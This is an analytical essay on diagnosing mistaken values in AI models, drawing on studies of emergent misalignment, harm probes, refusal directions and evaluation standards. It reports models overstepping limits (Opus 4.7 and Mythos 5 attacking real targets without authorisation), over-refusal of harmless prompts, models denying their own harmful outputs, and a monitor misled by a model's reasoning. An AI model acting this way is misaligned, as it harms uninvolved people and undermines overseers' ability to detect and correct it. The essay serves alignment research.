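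Claude Opus 4.7 made the second kind of error. It identified its target as a real company in 89% of answers, but classified the attack as authorised because the company was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. In replays, further evidence that the company was real only reduced how often the model continued to act against it from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. Whenever the researchers asked who had granted permission, Opus 4.7 answered that it had none.

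A separate incident shows why a premise that a model states in its reasoning is poor evidence of what caused its actions. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it targeted a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the evaluation (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reproduced the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so the false premise can't explain those attacks.

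False premises of this kind can also mislead the systems that monitor a model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The monitor flagged about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. Reading a model's chain of thought usually helps a monitor catch lies, but a monitor that accepts the model's account of the facts will also accept any mistakes in it.

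The premise may have come from training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes during training that it is in a simulation is usually right. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards the same conclusion whenever they are uncertain.

### Whether harmful models know that they do harm

A model that misjudged all kinds of harm would presumably describe itself as harmless. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on emergently misaligned models in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

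At each stage, they gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke stereotypes, abuse or dangerous advice, and scored the most harmful of ten responses to each. They also asked the models to rate themselves, for example by choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or by giving a number. The self-rating prompts contained no examples of the models' own behaviour.

Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated harmfulness rose and fell with measured harmfulness (a rank correlation of 0.79). Most of these models therefore did not regard themselves as harmless. But the 15 versions fall into three groups (original, misaligned and retrained), so differences between the groups could account for much of the correlation.

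The models' self-ratings also matched their behaviour less closely after the corrective training. For the trivia models, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales are not directly comparable, because the first counts only the worst of ten responses. Still, the self-ratings improved much more than the behaviour, and someone who relied on them would have overestimated how well the retraining worked.

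Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a sharper mismatch in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six narrow harmful datasets, then asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system. The table gives the share of 350 questions on which at least one of ten responses was harmful, and the description each model chose.

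| Training data | Harmful responses | Description chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | Misaligned, in 96–100% of runs |
| Insecure code | 65% | Aligned, in every run |
| Security advice | 97% | Aligned, in every run |
| Legal advice | 92% | Aligned, in every run |

Other results make it unlikely that the last three models sincerely believe they are harmless, although they appear to. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the model trained on insecure code one of its own responses next to an invented alternative, it identified its own response 97% of the time when that response was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. If the model considered its harmful responses acceptable, it would have little reason to deny writing them. It seems to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones in much the usual way, but to be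 wrong about which kind it tends to write.

That would be a mistaken belief the model has about itself, if it is a belief at all. A language model has learned from its training how a typical AI assistant describes itself, and it can give that description without using any information about its own behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues make the same point about the models that called themselves misaligned, which may only have been answering as a malicious character would. Haralambiev's hostile model may likewise have claimed to be protecting people only because it had learned to talk that way.

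The self-reports were also inconsistent. The three models that always chose the aligned description still rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 for misalignment when asked directly, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. Vaugrante and colleagues' models trained on insecure code gave themselves a similar average score of 0.36, so the apparent conflict between the two papers may be partly due to how the questions were asked.

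In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues also found one direction for harmful behaviour and another for self-assessment in the models' activations. The two were nearly at right angles, so a change along one barely affects the measurement along the other. This is consistent with a model's behaviour changing while its self-description stays the same. It does not show that the self-description is sincere, because a learned phrase could also have its own direction.

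A better way to test a model's standard is to have it judge responses without asking it who wrote them. Weckauff and colleagues had each of six models rate the others' responses for harm from 1 to 5. All six rated harmless responses too high and harmful ones too low. Training may have distorted their standards, but uncertainty would produce the same pattern. A model that always guessed 3 would rate responses that deserve a 1 two points too high and those that deserve a 5 two points too low.

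### Reading harm from activations

If a model's self-description is unreliable, its activations might show more directly what it treats as harmful. Much of the relevant research began with refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced them to one direction in a model's activations. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean activation on harmful ones, which is called the difference-in-means method.

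Models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so comparing these prompts cannot separate a representation of harm from a representation of refusal. Jayabahu's probes had the same problem when the truth and the expected answer always matched. Separating harm from refusal requires cases where they differ, such as harmless requests that a model refuses.

Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and later work partly supports them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model and found that it detects harm in its middle layers, in a form that different languages share, and writes the refusal in later ones. The researchers measured the angle θ between the harm direction, a, and the change that accompanies a refusal, b:

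cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of the two representations is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It stayed between −0.10 and 0.10, which corresponds to an angle between 84° and 96°. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) likewise found the two representations "partially distinct" in hostile conversations, and harmfulness was generally easier to read.

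*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports evidence that seems to point the other way. The researchers also found a cosine of about 0.1 at first, and took it to mean that refusal depends on something separate from harm. They then varied harm and alarming wording independently. The model refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words, but also refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Those mistaken refusals had made harm and refusal look less related than they were, so the researchers dropped the claim.

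The findings are compatible if a model first represents harm along one direction and then refusal along another. Refusal would then usually follow harm but be distinct from it. On either account, a refusal is weak evidence of what a model considers harmful. The model refused most of the harmless prompts with alarming words, yet they scored only 0.23 on a harm probe, compared with 0.98 for the harmful prompts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly found that a model's representations of harmless requests it had wrongly refused lay among those of requests it had answered.

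It is less clear whether a harm probe could reveal a model's own standard of harm, because researchers choose the examples used to fit the probe. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, derives its harm direction from 450 prompts in a public set of harmful requests and 450 from a set of ordinary ones. A probe fitted this way starts from the researchers' standard, and high accuracy on similar prompts shows only that the model can represent that standard.

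A probe is more informative when applied to cases it wasn't fitted to. To test the hospital assistant, researchers could fit a probe to actions that almost everyone would call harmful or harmless, then apply it to two matched replies, one that hides the diagnosis and one that gently discloses it. Suppose a typical harmless action scores 0 and a typical harmful one scores 1. If the reply that hides the diagnosis scores 0.1 and the one that discloses it scores 0.7, the assistant apparently represents honesty as more harmful. Comparing matched replies is important because any mention of cancer might raise both scores.

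Such a result would be suggestive at best. The probe might be detecting what the assistant expects its overseers to call harmful, or what people commonly say about harm. The result also would not show which of the three errors was responsible, so the researchers would have to correct the premise and the classification and measure the scores again. The studies of refusal mostly concern requests from users, and a model may represent the harm in someone else's request differently from the harm in its own actions. An earlier version of the assistant could help as a reference model, since it might score the two replies in the opposite order. Sturgeon and colleagues found this kind of shift for claims that praise the perpetrators of atrocities.

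Unsupervised methods do not use the researchers' labels, but they do not reliably find a moral standard. Canavan and colleagues found that these methods score contested political claims about as confidently as maths solutions.

The methods may also measure something other than what a researcher wants. Canavan and colleagues used the methods to label news site comments for sexual explicitness. For all but one method, the labels matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better. A researcher looking for a model's view of harm might likewise get its view of rudeness or politics.

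### What to compare a model's judgment with

An evaluator who knows exactly what a model considers harmful still needs a standard to show that the model is mistaken. The most convenient standard is a set of written principles, because anyone can read them and an evaluator can point to the one that a model broke.

A principle can also establish that a model acted wrongly without establishing what it believed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the guidance in Anthropic's constitution for Claude that "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". By that standard, Mythos 5 acted wrongly whether or not it sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Such a standard is useful because models are often aware of being tested. According to cheema, Anthropic found internal signs that this awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of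 its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

But someone has to apply a principle to each case, and wrong classifications arise at that step. The hospital assistant could endorse a rule against deceiving patients and still break it every day. Written principles also give little guidance when two of them conflict, unless they are ranked.

Expert panels can apply principles to difficult cases. Doctors know what delay does to cancer patients and what counts as adequate disclosure, so their judgment is a good check on the assistant's premises and classifications. They have less authority over how much a patient's freedom to choose should count against her distress, and professional opinion on that question has changed. Around 1960, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, and by the end of the 1970s most preferred to tell them. A panel in 1960 might well have approved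 of the assistant.

Surveys of the public are more suitable for questions of weighting, since patients live with the consequences. They are a poor guide to medical facts, and answers may differ between countries, since some people expect doctors to speak to the family first. Disagreeing with the majority does not always make a view mistaken. If 55% of people favour disclosure in some unusual case and 45% oppose it, an evaluator has little basis for calling either view an error in a model.

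Contrasting cases avoid some of this disagreement. The evaluator writes pairs of cases that differ in one respect and keeps only those on which nearly everyone agrees. For example, two patients ask for their test results, but one has signed a request not to hear bad news until her daughter arrives. Most people would accept a short delay for her but not for the other patient. If a model treats the two alike, the evaluator can conclude that it has overlooked an important difference, without needing a complete theory of medical ethics.

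The evaluator should score whole pairs rather than single cases. Suppose there are 20 pairs, and withholding the diagnosis is acceptable in exactly one case of each. A model that always withholds it gets 20 of the 40 cases right but none of the pairs. However, a model can pass every pair whose answers people agree on and still be badly wrong about a case that people disagree about or have never considered.

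A reference model can serve as a fifth standard, though a limited one. Vaugrante and colleagues gave their models a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and authority, and measured how much the answers differed from the original model's. This comparison can show that training changed a model's values, but not whether they changed for the worse.

No single standard works for all three kinds of error. Fact-checking is the right remedy for a false premise. Written principles and experts are most useful for errors of classification, while public judgment and contrasting cases are most useful for errors of weighting.

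### The builders' values

Whoever builds a detector of mistaken values has to decide which values are mistaken. Critics can object that such a detector enforces its builders' values and treats disagreement with them as error. If a model reached a better view of a moral question than its developers, the detector would flag that view as mistaken. For example, most American doctors around 1960 preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, so a detector built on their preferences would have flagged an assistant that did.

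Existing research gives the objection some support. Weckauff and colleagues produced harmful responses for comparison by instructing a model to take a "harmful, unfiltered stance", including views that "challenge mainstream progressive norms". Those views include ordinary conservative opinions as well as ones almost anyone would consider harmful, such as contempt for a racial group. A detector trained on such examples might learn to treat ordinary conservative opinions as signs of misalignment. OpenAI's models scored the responses for harm in both this work and that of Vaugrante and colleagues, so the scores also reflect whatever standard OpenAI trained into those models.

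One reply is that many dangerous misjudgments don't depend on contested values. People who disagree about politics can agree that the internet was real and that nobody had authorised Opus 4.7 to attack a company. This reply works well for false premises and reasonably well for classification, but hardly at all for weighting, where people disagree about the values themselves.

Defenders can also have a detector call a belief mistaken only when nearly everyone agrees that it is, and report contested beliefs without calling them errors. Such a detector will miss any moral mistake that nearly everyone shares. In a society that accepted slavery, for instance, it would not have flagged the belief that slavery is acceptable.

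Another reply is that developers shape a model's values in training with or without a detector, and that publishing the detector's standard at least lets outsiders see and dispute it. That is a good reason to publish the standard, but the standard could still be wrong. A developer who trains a model until the detector stops flagging it will have enforced the standard even if it is wrong.

If several groups with different outlooks wrote the standards, any one builder would have less influence. When their detectors disagree about a judgment, people can examine the case before anyone retrains the model. They should also consider the model's reasons, because a detector would flag a model for noticing a real moral error as well as for making one.
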